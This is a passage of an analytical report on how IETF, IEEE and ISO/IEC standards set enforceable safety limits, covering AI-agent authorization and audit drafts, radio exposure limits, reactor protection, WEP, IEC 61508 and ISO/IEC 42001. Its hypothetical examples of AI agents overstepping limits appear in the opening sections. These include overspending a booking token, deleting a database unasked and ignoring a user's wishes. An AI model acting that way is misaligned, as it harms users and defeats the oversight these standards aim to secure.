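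Such tokens are the closest thing in the agent work to a limit on behaviour. Suppose a user gives an agent a token for one hotel booking of up to €200. If the agent tries to book a room for €900, the hotel's server can refuse, whatever the model outputs. The user would choose the limit, but a standard could require every server to enforce it, much as TLS 1.3 requires fresh key exchange.

Another July session, DAWN, dealt with how agents and other programs find one another. It too ended without a charter. According to the IETF's minutes, the area director, Éric Vyncke, thought a discussion in September could lead to a decision by November. One participant argued that the group should define trust before defining discovery.

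A third proposal, AUDIT, deals with records of what agents do. In May 2026 Mirja Kühlewind and Henk Birkholz circulated a draft charter, which Brooks (2026) reproduces in a mailing list reply. Under this draft, the records would link a user's prompts and approvals, including "human-in-the-loop decisions", to the agent's subsequent actions. The group "will not define auditing policies or compliance frameworks" and would leave those to others. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) likewise builds on existing IETF work, including a system that makes it hard to deny later that a record existed.

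Recording approvals is different from requiring them. Suppose someone asks an agent to tidy a company's cloud account, and it deletes a customer database without asking. A good audit record would show who started the agent, under what authority, which command deleted the database, and that nobody approved it. This would be very useful to investigators, but the agent would conform to the standard just as well as one that had asked first.

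AUDIT met at the November meeting in San Francisco, where the IETF's agenda set aside 30 of the session's 90 minutes for open discussion of the scope and charter. The OAuth group also met jointly with WIMSE, a working group on how programs prove their identity to each other. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a debate there about whether an identifier should name a piece of software or one running copy of it. The difference matters when an agent creates a second agent to do part of a job.

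Flanagan also worries that services could use agents' identifiers to infer private details of a person's life, such as a medical condition or a search for a new job. This is a difficult problem for the IETF because records detailed enough to hold an agent's owner responsible can also enable the kind of monitoring that RFC 7258 calls an attack.

New proposals kept appearing after the meeting. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes two unrelated proposals that are both called AAuth. One has gone to the OpenID Foundation, a separate body that works on digital identity, and the other would extend OAuth. WIMSE is working on a third proposal, the AI Identity Management System. All three concern an agent's identity and permissions.

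### The IETF on the four-part test

| Requirement | Names a harm | Limit the maker cannot choose | Check | Fails a wanted product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong security in every protocol (RFC 3365) | Yes | Partly, since designers decide what is appropriate | Review of the document only | Not by itself |
| Security Considerations section (RFC 3552) | Yes | No | Review of the document only | No |
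| Monitoring as an attack (RFC 7258) | Yes | No | No | No |
| No static RSA in TLS 1.3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Draft charters for AI agents | In part | No | No | No |

TLS 1.3's ban on static RSA is a demanding safety requirement. It protects people from having their recorded traffic read, and it ruled out a design that banks and equipment makers wanted to keep. Compliance doesn't require laboratory testing, because a server that offers only static RSA cannot complete a TLS 1.3 connection with browsers or other companies' products.

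This check does not detect a server that reuses its Diffie-Hellman number, so ETSI's variant works with ordinary browsers. Forward secrecy as a whole therefore fails the test, although the ban on static RSA passes.

An AI agent that ignores its user's wishes would get past the check too, because it can still follow the communication protocol correctly. Rescorla and Korver assumed in RFC 3552 that the attacker controls the network and that the computers at each end are sound, but here the agent at one end is at fault. The IETF could still require the server at the other end to refuse any request that exceeds the agent's permissions, but none of the draft charters commits a group to writing that requirement.

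## IEEE: radiation limits, nuclear protection systems and AI ethics standards

Unlike the IETF, whose rules govern what computers send one another, IEEE also writes standards for equipment that can burn people or expose them to radiation. Its committees have set limits on the radio power a body may absorb and design rules for the systems that shut down nuclear reactors. Other IEEE committees wrote the first encryption for Wi-Fi, which proved insecure within a few years. Others wrote a series of standards on the ethics of autonomous systems, which leave most of the hard decisions to the maker.

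### Limits on exposure to radio waves

Radio waves heat the body. IEEE C95.1 measures this heating by the specific absorption rate (SAR), the power a body absorbs divided by its mass, in watts per kilogram (W/kg). For comparison, a resting adult generates a little over 1 W/kg of heat.

The limits rest on experiments in which researchers trained rats and monkeys to press levers for food and then exposed them to radio waves. At about 4 W/kg over the whole body, the animals slowed down or stopped working, and their temperature had typically risen by about a degree. The committee treated 4 W/kg as the threshold of harm and divided it by ten to get a limit of 0.4 W/kg for people who work near transmitters. It divided that limit by five to get 0.08 W/kg for the public, who may be ill, very young or exposed all day.

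IEEE's official interpretation of the 2005 edition exempts transmitters from whole-body absorption assessment if their power is at most 28 W, or 5.6 W where the public limit applies. These figures are the two absorption limits multiplied by 70 kg, roughly an adult's weight. A 20 kg child who absorbed 5.6 W would receive 0.28 W/kg, more than three times the public limit, but a body absorbs only part of what a transmitter emits.

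A phone emits far less than 5.6 W but concentrates it in a small part of the head. The 1991 edition therefore also limited local exposure of the public to 1.6 W/kg, averaged over any one gram of tissue. To check a phone, a laboratory sets it to transmit at full power against a head-shaped shell filled with liquid that conducts like tissue. A robot then moves a measuring probe through the liquid. IEEE lists a joint procedure with the IEC for such measurements on hand-held and body-worn devices.

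The current edition of the standard covers the general public and people permitted in restricted areas, but not patients under medical care or informed research volunteers (IEEE, 2019). The standard averages whole-body exposure over 30 minutes and local exposure over six minutes, according to IEEE ICES (2019), the committee responsible for it.

These limits have constrained products. The 1982 edition exempted most radios under 7 W, which covered the early mobile phones, and the 1991 edition ended the exemption for transmitters held against the body. In 1996 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) made the one-gram limit a condition for selling phones in the United States. Many tablets now have sensors that cut the transmitting power when a person is close, which somewhat worsens reception.

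The committee later loosened the local limit. The 2005 edition of its standard allows 2 W/kg averaged over ten grams of tissue, a larger mass than before, which lowers the average around a hot spot. The FCC kept the older limit, so American law is stricter than the current version of the standard it came from.

Critics have long objected to the committee's membership. The US Navy co-sponsored the project from 1960, and a Motorola scientist and a Navy scientist, whose employers both depended on transmitters, co-chaired the subcommittee that revised the limits for 2005. The critics argue that this gave the committee reason to count only heating as harm and to dismiss studies reporting effects at lower levels. In 1993 the Environmental Protection Agency advised the FCC against adopting the IEEE limits in full, and the FCC took many of its limits on field strength from another body.

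Corporate votes probably did not determine the 0.4 and 0.08 W/kg limits, because the International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection, which does not admit industry employees, arrived at the same numbers in 1998. But the two groups read much the same literature and both started from heating, so their agreement is weaker evidence that heating is the only harm that matters. In 2018 the US National Toxicology Program reported more heart tumours in male rats exposed to between 1.5 and 6 W/kg for about nine hours a day over two years. The lowest dose was about 19 times the public limit of 0.08 W/kg, so the result does not show that the limit is too high, but it does concern a kind of harm that the lever-pressing experiments could not have detected.

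### Shutting down a reactor

When pressure, temperature or power in a nuclear reactor goes out of range, a protection system must shut the reactor down automatically. IEEE 603 sets criteria for these systems and for others that keep the reactor safe afterwards, such as emergency cooling. Its central rule, the single-failure criterion, requires the safety systems to still work after any one component has failed.

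To apply the rule, the analyst assumes an accident, every failure it would cause, and every hidden fault that routine tests could not reveal. The analyst then adds one more failure, wherever it would do the most damage, and everything that failure would cause. The systems must still perform all their safety functions.

Suppose a reactor must shut down when its pressure gets too high. With a single pressure sensor, one fault defeats the system. With two sensors, either of which can trigger a shutdown, the system still works if one sensor dies, but a sensor that wrongly reads high will stop the plant unnecessarily. With three sensors and a rule that any two can trigger a shutdown, if one sensor dies, the other two can still shut the reactor down, and if one wrongly reads high, the reactor keeps running.

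This design can still fail the criterion:

- If A and B share a power supply, one fault in the supply removes both and leaves only C. The designer has to give each its own supply.
- If the accident is a burst steam pipe next to C's cable, the accident takes out C. If A is then the single failure, B cannot trigger a shutdown alone.
- If no test can reveal that C is stuck, the analyst must treat it as already stuck, with the same result.

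A fourth sensor, D, solves the last two problems, because B and D can still vote together. It also lets staff take one sensor out for testing while the other three still tolerate a fault. Many reactors have four channels for these reasons.

Unlike some IEC standards for machinery, the criterion does not set a maximum probability of failure. It leaves some room for judgement, since IEEE's corrections to the 1991 edition allow a probabilistic assessment to exclude failures that "are not credible". The maker must also carry out such an assessment if there is reason to think that a design meets the criterion but is still not reliable enough. A companion standard, IEEE 379, sets out an acceptable method of analysis but, according to its scope in IEEE (1994), does not itself force compliance on any system.

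American law does that. The regulation 10 CFR 50.55a(h) makes IEEE's documents binding on the owners of nuclear plants by incorporating them by reference, so that breaching the standard breaches the law. The proposed rule in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025) sets out which edition applies:

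| Plant | Standard its systems must meet |
|---|---|
| Construction permit before 1971 | IEEE 603-1991, or the terms of the plant's original licence |
| Construction permit from 1971 to May 1999 | IEEE 279, the predecessor of 603, or IEEE 603-1991 |
| Application from 13 May 1999 | IEEE 603-1991 |

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) checks conformity with IEEE Std. 603 when it reviews a design, and its *Guidance for Evaluation of Conformance to IEEE Std. 603* explains how reviewers should do this. The review can stop a design. In 2010, NRC staff objected that the supposedly separate channels in Areva's planned American version of its EPR reactor exchanged too much data to count as independent, and Areva revised them.

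Nuclear regulation lags behind the IEEE standards it adopts. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1999) explained that its regulation still required IEEE 279 after IEEE had withdrawn it. The 1991 edition of IEEE 603 became law eight years after IEEE issued it, and the 2018 edition has taken at least as long. In September 2026, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) listed 30 October as the planned date for the final rule.

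The main addition in the 2018 edition concerns common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several channels at once. If each of three sensors independently fails to respond once in a thousand times, at least two will fail together about three times in a million. If one failure in twenty disables all three, at least two will fail together about fifty times in a million, and adding more identical sensors barely helps. Software makes this worse because identical computers contain identical bugs. For the same reason, three copies of one AI model checking each other's work are not independent channels.

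The new clause says that the design "shall address" common-cause failures that could defeat a safety function. The NRC proposed to treat only that sentence as a requirement and the rest of the clause, which describes methods, as guidance, because the list of methods was incomplete and lacked flexibility that the commissioners had recently approved. How strict the clause is therefore depends on the NRC's reviewers. "Address" is much looser than the wording of the single-failure criterion, perhaps because shared software bugs are harder to find than a shared power cable.

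The NRC may also loosen 50.55a. In July 2026 it proposed letting companies request alternatives to more of the regulation's requirements, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026).

### Wi-Fi's first encryption

IEEE 802.11, the Wi-Fi standard, first appeared in 1997. Its purpose was to let one company's laptop use another company's access point. The committee knew that anyone nearby could pick up the signal, so it included an encryption method called Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP), which was meant only to make wireless about as private as a cable.

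WEP turned a secret key into a stream of random-looking bits and combined it with the message. This kind of encryption is safe only if the stream never repeats, because an eavesdropper who has two messages encrypted with the same stream can combine them and cancel it out. To vary the stream, WEP added a 24-bit number to the key for each packet of data. An access point sending full-sized packets at 11 megabits per second would use all of the roughly 16.8 million possible numbers in about five hours and then start repeating them.

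The standard also used a 40-bit key, partly so that companies could export the products under the American rules that the IETF had decided two years earlier to disregard. Longer keys would not have made WEP secure. In 2001 the cryptographers Scott Fluhrer, Itsik Mantin and Adi Shamir showed that some of the 24-bit numbers leaked information about the secret key one byte at a time. An attacker could recover the key by listening to a few million packets, and the work grew only in proportion to the key's length. Free software that automated the attack appeared within weeks.

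IEEE standardised a replacement, 802.11i, in June 2004. It uses the Advanced Encryption Standard, a cipher that NIST had selected in an open competition. In 2003 the Wi-Fi Alliance, a trade association that certifies products, had introduced a stopgap that much existing equipment could run. From 2006 the Alliance refused its logo to new devices without the stronger method. But shops continued to use old equipment, and in 2005 thieves got into the American retailer TJX through a store's weakly protected wireless network and stole at least 45 million card numbers.

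WEP passed an IEEE ballot that needed 75% approval. The voters were able to judge whether companies could build it and whether their products would work together, and they were right on both points. The procedure did not require them to ask cryptographers to try to break it, as the TLS 1.3 working group later did with its own protocol.

### The 7000 series

In 2016 IEEE began a programme on the ethics of autonomous and intelligent systems, which led to a series of standards numbered from 7000.

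IEEE 7000 (2021) sets out a process for designing a product. The maker describes how people will use the product, consults those it may affect, identifies the values at stake, ranks them and turns them into requirements that engineers can trace through the design. Two companies could both conform to the standard and still build care-home robots that treat privacy differently. One might hear mostly from residents, rank privacy first and switch off the camera in bedrooms, while the other hears mostly from families, ranks reassurance first and leaves the camera on.

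IEEE 7001 (2021) defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for each of several groups, including users, the public and accident investigators. At level 1, users get a description of how the system works and examples of what it does. At level 3, they can ask why the system has just done something and get an immediate explanation. At level 5, the system explains itself continuously and adapts to each user's needs. An assessor can determine which level a system has reached, but whoever specifies the system decides which level it needs.

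IEEE 7009 (2024) covers fail-safe design, which means a system ends up in a safe state when it breaks down. For example, a delivery robot that loses its cameras should stop by the kerb. The standard's stated scope includes procedures for measuring, testing and certifying how well a system fails safely, on a scale from weak to strong. Without a minimum grade, these procedures assess how safely a system fails but don't require it to reach any particular level.

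Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023, *AI Watch*) examined eight IEEE documents, some still in draft, for the EU's Joint Research Centre to see how far they could support the AI Act. Two experts assessed each document separately, then agreed on scores from 0 to 1 for how fully it covered the relevant articles. The assessment was favourable overall. The researchers found IEEE 7000 more prescriptive and product-oriented than the other international standards they had reviewed, and gave it 0.56 on risk management. The draft of IEEE 7001 scored 0.75 on record-keeping.

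The report nevertheless found little that would count as a limit. Soler Garrido and colleagues wrote that following IEEE 7000 does not guarantee that a maker's ethical criteria match the risks the AI Act covers, although the standard does give priority to legal requirements. In the draft of 7001, they found that terms such as "detailed" and "appropriate" needed tighter definitions, and that some of the highest levels demanded explanations that current methods might be unable to provide. The draft, which scored only 0.38 on human oversight, helped people understand a system but offered little on how to intervene in it.

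IEEE has also written certification criteria, which focus more on outcomes than its standards do. Soler Garrido and colleagues found that scoring the evidence relied heavily on the assessor's judgment, so two competent assessors might reach different verdicts on the same product. IEEE later developed a fuller procedure for applying the criteria, which the researchers expected to help.

One of the eight documents, on evaluating deep learning, comes closer to an evaluation protocol. It lists indexes for assessing a model's reliability, covering factors such as code errors, the influence of training data and inputs designed to fool the model. According to the report, the processes are clear but technical detail is scarce, and two systems assessed this way would probably not be equally robust.

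Evidence that organisations use the IEEE 7000 series is limited. According to the Joint Research Centre's report, organisations had already adopted IEEE 7000 in practice, and ISO and IEC republished it as a joint standard in 2022. Vienna's municipal utility group put an AI system that sorts customers' emails through IEEE's certification scheme. But conformity with the series does not carry the legal presumption of conformity that Europe's harmonised standards do, and no regulator like the NRC can refuse a licence to those who do not follow it.

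IEEE's newer work covers AI models and agents more directly. In January 2025 it published IEEE 7003, on bias in algorithms, and later that year IEEE 3119, a process for public bodies that buy AI systems. Working groups were also drafting three other documents. P3394 is an interface for agents built on large language models, so its purpose is compatibility. P3396 covers the evaluation of AI risk and safety, but IEEE classes it as a recommended practice, which offers only guidance. P3395, on safeguards and controls for AI models, is being drafted as a full standard, so it could set limits if the group agrees on any.

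### IEEE on the four-part test

| Requirement | Names a harm | Limit the maker cannot choose | Check | Fails a wanted product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure limits (C95.1) | Yes | Yes | Laboratory measurement | Yes, where law applies them |
| Single-failure criterion (603) | Yes | Yes, apart from failures judged not credible | Analysis, which the NRC reviews | Yes |
| Common-cause failure (603-2018) | Yes | No, it must only be "addressed" | NRC review | Depends on the NRC |
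| WEP (802.11) | Yes | No, encryption was optional | Compatibility only | No |
| Ethical design process (7000) | The maker identifies it | No | Review of records | No |
| Transparency levels (7001) | In part | No | Assessment of the level | No |
| Fail-safe design (7009) | Yes | No | Grading on a scale | No |

IEEE has therefore produced two demanding safety requirements, on radio exposure and on reactor protection. Both also benefited the companies and agencies they constrained. A radar operator or phone maker that stays under the C95.1 limits can cite that compliance to people who fear its transmitters. Reactor owners needed a licence anyway, and they could use 603 to design for one. The two-out-of-three vote also protects them from false alarms, which can cause needless shutdowns costing hundreds of thousands of dollars a day.

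Like the lorry makers in the earlier example, most AI developers have none of these benefits, since they can sell a model without a licence. But 7009 already provides a scale for failing safely, so a regulator or large buyer could set a demanding requirement by naming a type of system and the lowest grade it would accept.

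## ISO and IEC: failure limits for machinery, management processes for AI

IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, sets numerical limits on how often safety equipment may fail. It covers equipment that shuts down a chemical process or stops a machine before it hurts someone. The IEC first published it in the late 1990s and revised it in 2010. The standard includes a scale of safety grades, from which a regulator or a large buyer can choose a minimum. The joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, SC 42, has so far produced mostly vocabulary, guidance and rules for managing organisations.

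### Safety functions and their levels

Engineers who follow IEC 61508 first try to design a hazard out, then add guards and protective devices, and finally warn users about the remaining risk. Functional safety concerns the protective devices.

Suppose a pump fills a tank with flammable solvent. If the ordinary controls fail and the level gets too high, a separate sensor detects the high level, a controller reads the sensor, and a valve closes the inlet. Together, these three parts perform a safety function, an action that brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a particular hazardous event threatens. If any of the three breaks, the function fails.

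The standard grades safety functions by four safety integrity levels (SILs). PR electronics and Pepperl+Fuchs, two makers of industrial electronics, give their customers the ranges:

| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Most frequent failure allowed in nonstop use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Once in 11 years |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Once in 114 years |
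| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | Once in 1,140 years |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | Once in 11,400 years |

The standard limits the chance of failing when needed for functions that act at most once a year, like the one on the tank. A light curtain that stops a press whenever a hand reaches in may act many times a day, so the standard limits its dangerous failures per hour instead.

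### From a tolerable accident rate to a level

For example, with invented figures, suppose the tank's ordinary controls would overfill it once in ten years, and one overfill in five would start a fire that kills a worker. Without a safety function, the tank would cause 0.02 deaths a year, or one every 50 years. If the owner tolerates 0.0001 deaths a year, or one every 10,000 years, the safety function may fail in at most 0.0001 ÷ 0.02 = 0.005 of cases. That is one overfill in 200, which is within the range for SIL 2.

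The specification has to include the figure of 0.005 as well as the level, because a function at the weak end of SIL 2 fails almost one time in 100. That would mean a death about every 5,000 years, twice the rate the owner accepted.

Other safeguards reduce the requirement. If the owner adds an overflow pipe that carries the solvent to a safe pit nine times out of ten, the death rate without the safety function drops to 0.002 a year. The function is then allowed to fail one time in 20, which is SIL 1.

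The result depends heavily on the tolerable rate. For the same tank without the overflow pipe, an owner who tolerates only one death in 100,000 years needs SIL 3, while an owner who tolerates one in 1,000 years needs only SIL 1. IEC 61508 does not set this rate. According to the draft scope of the next edition, which the British standards body BSI put out for comment, the standard defines the levels but leaves it to people who know a particular industry to determine which level its risks require.

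Others can take the choice of level away from the owner. Committees for particular industries write their own standards using the same levels, such as IEC 62061 for machinery, which IEC (2026) reissued in March. A buyer can specify a level in a contract. Ladkin (2008) writes that Britain's Health and Safety Executive uses IEC 61508 to judge whether a safety-critical system has reduced risk "as low as reasonably practicable", as English law requires. Without these constraints, an owner can use a lower level by tolerating more deaths.

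### Hardware by calculation, software by method

Hardware parts fail at random, at rates their makers can estimate. Suppose the tank's sensor, controller and valve together develop a dangerous fault once in a million hours, and the fault stays hidden until somebody tests the equipment. A year has 8,760 hours, so the chance of such a fault arising in any year is about 0.0088. If staff test the function once a year, a fault stays hidden for half a year on average. The chance that the function is broken when the tank overfills is therefore about 0.0088 ÷ 2 = 0.0044, which meets the owner's limit of 0.005. If staff test it only every two years, the chance doubles to 0.0088, which exceeds the owner's limit but is still within SIL 2.

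Another engineer with the same failure data would calculate the same answer. But ABB, an industrial automation company, tells its customers that they must also show that the design has enough redundancy for its level and that the makers guarded against design errors.

Software needs different evidence because it does not wear out. A bug is present from the day a programmer writes it, and the program fails whenever the conditions that trigger it occur. Engineers call this a systematic failure, and only a change to the design or the way people make or use the product can remove it. Part 3 of IEC 61508 therefore lists development techniques with a grade for each level. Testing every branch of the code, for example, is "recommended" at SIL 1 and SIL 2 and "highly recommended" at SIL 3 and SIL 4. A team that skips a highly recommended technique has to explain why and get the assessor's agreement.

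A claim that software is fit for SIL 3 therefore describes how a team developed it, not a measured rate of less than one failure per thousand demands. The techniques are sensible, but there is little evidence that a given set of them produces a given failure rate, and testing directly for very rare failures takes a huge number of trials.

The IEC does not check products. It has no mark of approval and takes no responsibility for equipment declared to conform to its standards, according to its introduction to the series (IEC, 2005). Outside companies do the checking. Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025) notes that component makers often pay for an assessment by one of the TÜVs, a group of German testing companies, so that they can reuse the component in several industries.

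The IEC's members probably accepted these limits more easily than the lorry makers would have accepted compulsory brakes. Component makers can charge more for a higher level, so they print the table for their customers. Plant owners need some way to convince regulators and insurers. The committee also left the most divisive question, how many deaths to tolerate, to others.

### The AI committee

JTC 1 decided at a 2017 meeting in Vladivostok to create SC 42, and the committee first met in Beijing in April 2018, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). The American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat. Wael William Diab has chaired it since the start, and ISO says his term runs until the end of 2027.

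The committee has grown quickly. In December 2020 ISO counted 31 participating members, 16 observers and six published standards. By September 2025 the committee had 49 participating members, 26 observers, more than 800 experts, 40 publications and 61 active projects. ISO listed 43 publications in June 2026.

SC 42 has five working groups of its own, on foundational standards, data, trustworthiness, applications and computing methods. It shares six more with other committees, covering testing, health, functional safety, language processing, conformity assessment and finance. Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and other outside organisations can read drafts and comment as liaisons. They cannot vote, so groups that represent people whom AI might harm cannot block a weak text.

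Of the 43 publications, 19 have "overview", "guidance" or "framework" in their titles. Most of the rest cover data quality, terminology, big data or ways to describe a system. One of the drafts nearing publication in June 2026 covers human oversight of AI systems. Human oversight is important for alignment, but the draft's title describes it as guidance. SC 42 is also writing a series on testing AI systems, ISO/IEC 42119.

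In its 2025 plan, the committee's group on computing methods lists a "potential AGI related topic" (artificial general intelligence) under work five or more years away.

### ISO/IEC 42001, clause by clause

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is SC 42's best-known standard. It is a management-system standard for organisations that make or use AI, and outside auditors can certify them against it. The Bureau of Indian Standards reissued the text unchanged in 2024 as *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System*. Clauses 1 to 3 contain the scope, references and definitions, and the requirements begin in clause 4.

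| Clause | What the organisation must do | What it decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Work out whom its AI affects and what they need | Which departments and products the system covers |
| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities | What the policy commits it to |
| 6. Planning | Assess and treat risks, assess impacts, set objectives | Which risks are acceptable and which controls to use |
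| 7. Support | Provide resources, competent staff and records | How much is enough |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the plans and repeat the assessments | How often to repeat them |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Measure results, audit itself, report to management | What to measure and how |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures to meet the requirements | Which corrections to make |

Clause 6 of ISO/IEC 42001 has the most influence on safety. The organisation must write criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, assess its AI against them, and choose controls to reduce the risks. Managers must then approve the plan for applying those controls and accept the remaining risk.

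Annex A lists controls that an organisation can choose from. The online guide *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 (AI Management System)* counts 38 of them under nine objectives, including data, suppliers and the system's life cycle. The organisation must explain in a "statement of applicability" why it has included or excluded each one. One control, on testing, requires the organisation to document how it verifies its AI system and to set its own criteria for doing so.

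Suppose two companies sell chatbots that advise on doses of medicine. The first accepts one dangerous answer in a million conversations, and the second accepts a thousand. Each company assesses its chatbot against its own limit, gets managers to approve the remaining risk, monitors the results and holds internal audits. Both can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001. An auditor might question the second company's limit, and clause 4 requires the company to consider its legal duties, but the standard contains no number that would let the auditor reject that limit.

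A company could still fail certification if it skipped its impact assessments or ignored its own rules. A certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year. In July 2025 ISO and the IEC added ISO/IEC 42006, which requires certifying bodies to have suitable expertise in AI. These checks concern the organisation, however, and the certificate may cover only part of it. If an organisation belongs to a larger one, 42001 defines "organization" as only the part of the larger one within the management system's scope.

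A single failure rate would make no sense for 42001, because the standard applies to any organisation that makes or uses AI, from a school to an arms company. But breadth alone does not explain the lack of limits. IEC 61508 also covers every industry, and the IEC dealt with this by defining four levels and letting others choose between them. SC 42 included nothing similar in 42001, so a regulator that wants strict conformity has no higher level to cite.

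### Risk guidance and impact assessment

ISO/IEC 23894 (2023), one of two companion documents that help organisations carry out clause 6, adapts ISO's general risk-management standard to AI. It describes how to identify, assess and treat risks such as safety failures and breaches of privacy. Because it only gives guidance, auditors cannot certify organisations against it.

ISO/IEC 42005 (May 2025) gives guidance on assessing how an AI system and its foreseeable uses may affect individuals, groups and society. An organisation using it describes the system, works out who could benefit or be harmed, and records the result. A company could follow this guidance, conclude that its hiring tool will wrongly reject many disabled applicants, and release the tool anyway. The record would be useful to a court or a journalist who obtained it, but the standard does not oblige the company to publish it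 or act on it.

### AI inside a safety function

SC 42 comes closest to product safety in its joint work with the IEC committee responsible for IEC 61508. The two committees began a report on functional safety and AI in April 2020, and it appeared in January 2024 as TR 5469. The Bureau of Indian Standards reprinted it unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report notes that mature functional safety standards did not deal with AI and that some forbade it. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, for example, marks the use of AI to correct faults as "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards.

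TR 5469 classifies AI in two ways. The first is its role, which the report calls the usage level. Take a driverless truck in a warehouse:

- **Level A:** the AI is part of the safety system. In A1 it can make decisions automatically, such as braking when it recognises a person. In A2 it cannot, and might only report that a camera is dirty.
- **Level B:** engineers use AI only while developing the safety system. Again, B1 allows automated decisions and B2 does not.
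- **Level C:** the AI is outside the safety function but affects it indirectly. A route planner that sends the truck past more people makes the brakes act more often.
- **Level D:** the AI cannot affect the safety function, because engineers have isolated it. It might schedule battery charging on a separate computer.

The report also sorts AI technology into three classes, according to whether anyone knows how to show that it is safe. For Class I, existing functional safety standards are enough. For Class II, engineers can fill the gaps in those standards with additional methods, such as further testing. For Class III, no known methods would reduce the risk enough. One system can contain several classes. The software libraries that run a neural network can be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

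For systems that existing standards cannot cover, TR 5469 suggests dividing the work into three stages: collecting data, training the model, and producing outputs. At each stage, engineers choose the properties they need, such as training data that includes people in dark clothing, and derive criteria for accepting the result.

Another option is to put an ordinary safety function around the AI. A laser scanner can stop the truck whenever anything comes within two metres. Engineers can calculate the scanner's failure rate as they did for the tank, and if the scanner works, it does not matter why the neural network steered towards someone. This works well when the safe state is easy to define, such as a stationary truck. It is harder to apply to a language model that writes software or gives advice, because a device that recognises dangerous text would probably need AI too.

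TR 5469 also defines harm as injury, damage to health, or damage to property or the environment. Under this definition, a model deceiving its users counts as harm only if the deception leads to one of these outcomes.

TR 5469 sets no requirements, and there were good technical reasons for that caution. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, surveyed the research and concluded that current methods could not deal with the problems inherent in AI systems. They did not expect formal proofs of safety for systems as complex as those in self-driving cars. They also noted that fine-tuning a model for a new task changes its behaviour, so engineers have to repeat any earlier validation.

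ISO/IEC TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469, is meant to have requirements, along with guidance and examples, in three parts. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, it covers AI within a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI system, and AI tools for designing safety functions. Engineers would use it alongside existing functional safety standards, so a product would still have to reach its SIL.

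SC 42 agreed to put the project to a vote in April 2023. In its 2025 plan, it expected the committee and technical-specification ballots within twelve months and publication within three years. The project record for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* shows that a comment period on Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026. In June, all three parts were still committee drafts. If publication comes at the end of the planned window, in 2028, eight years will have passed between SC 42 starting its first report on the subject and publishing its first requirements.

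Even then, TS 22440 will be a Technical Specification, which ISO and the IEC use when a subject is still developing or they cannot yet agree on a standard. The 2025 plan mentions turning it into a full standard later.

The new edition of IEC 61508 would give TS 22440 much more weight. The final vote on the edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026), and The 61508 Association, a British industry group, expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). Under the draft scope that BSI published, Part 1 applies to Class I software, and to Class II software only in combination with TS 22440. It includes no such provision for Class III software. The SILs can still apply to the hardware that runs Class III software, but meeting a SIL shows only that the computer is reliable, not that a neural network running on it won't mistake a person for a shadow.

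### Robustness of neural networks

A neural network is robust if its answer stays the same when its input changes slightly in ways that should not matter. The ISO/IEC 24029 series describes ways to assess this.

Suppose a small network reads the brightness of two pixels, each between 0 and 1. It doubles the first, subtracts the second, and reports a stop sign if the result is positive. Pixels of 0.6 and 0.5 give a result of 0.7. If glare can change each pixel by up to 0.1, the lowest possible result is 2 × 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.4, which is still positive, so glare of that size cannot make the network miss the sign. If glare can change each pixel by up to 0.25, the lowest possible result is 2 × 0.35 − 0.75 = −0.05, so the network can miss it.

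Formal methods extend this reasoning to networks with many layers. They can prove that no disturbance within a given size will cause a failure, which testing on samples cannot do. But the calculated worst case usually becomes more pessimistic with each layer, so a tool may fail to prove that a large network is robust even when it is.

Part 1 of the series, a Technical Report from 2021, surveys the available methods. Part 2, a full standard from 2023, covers how to select and apply formal methods. Part 3, on statistical methods, had finished its enquiry vote by June 2026. Part 2 provides a test method but sets no pass limit. Its user chooses which property to prove and how large a disturbance to consider, so in the example, a maker could prove that the network withstands a change of 0.01 and ignore stronger glare.

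Proofs of this kind are good evidence that a network withstands small disturbances, but they don't show much about how it handles unfamiliar situations. A network can be provably stable around every image in its test set and still misread a type of sign that the set doesn't include.

### What a management certificate is worth

Management standards may prepare organisations to meet later limits. The tank's failure figure of 0.0044 is true only if someone tests the equipment every year, records the result and repairs what is broken. IEC 61508 therefore includes management rules, and the new edition adds detail on staff competence and how independent the people checking safety must be. An AI developer with 42001 in place would already have test records, a person responsible for each system and a way to report problems. If a government then set a limit on dangerous answers, that developer could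 start measuring against it sooner than a competitor without those arrangements.

But a certificate also lets a company claim to be safe without showing that its product is safe. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with unapproved industrial silicone. The German company TÜV Rheinland, which audited its quality system under European law, visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and did not test the implants. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, when hundreds of thousands of women had the company's implants. Poly Implant Prothèse was breaking legal requirements for its product, but an auditor working to 42001 would have no product requirements to compare a model with unless another rule supplied them.

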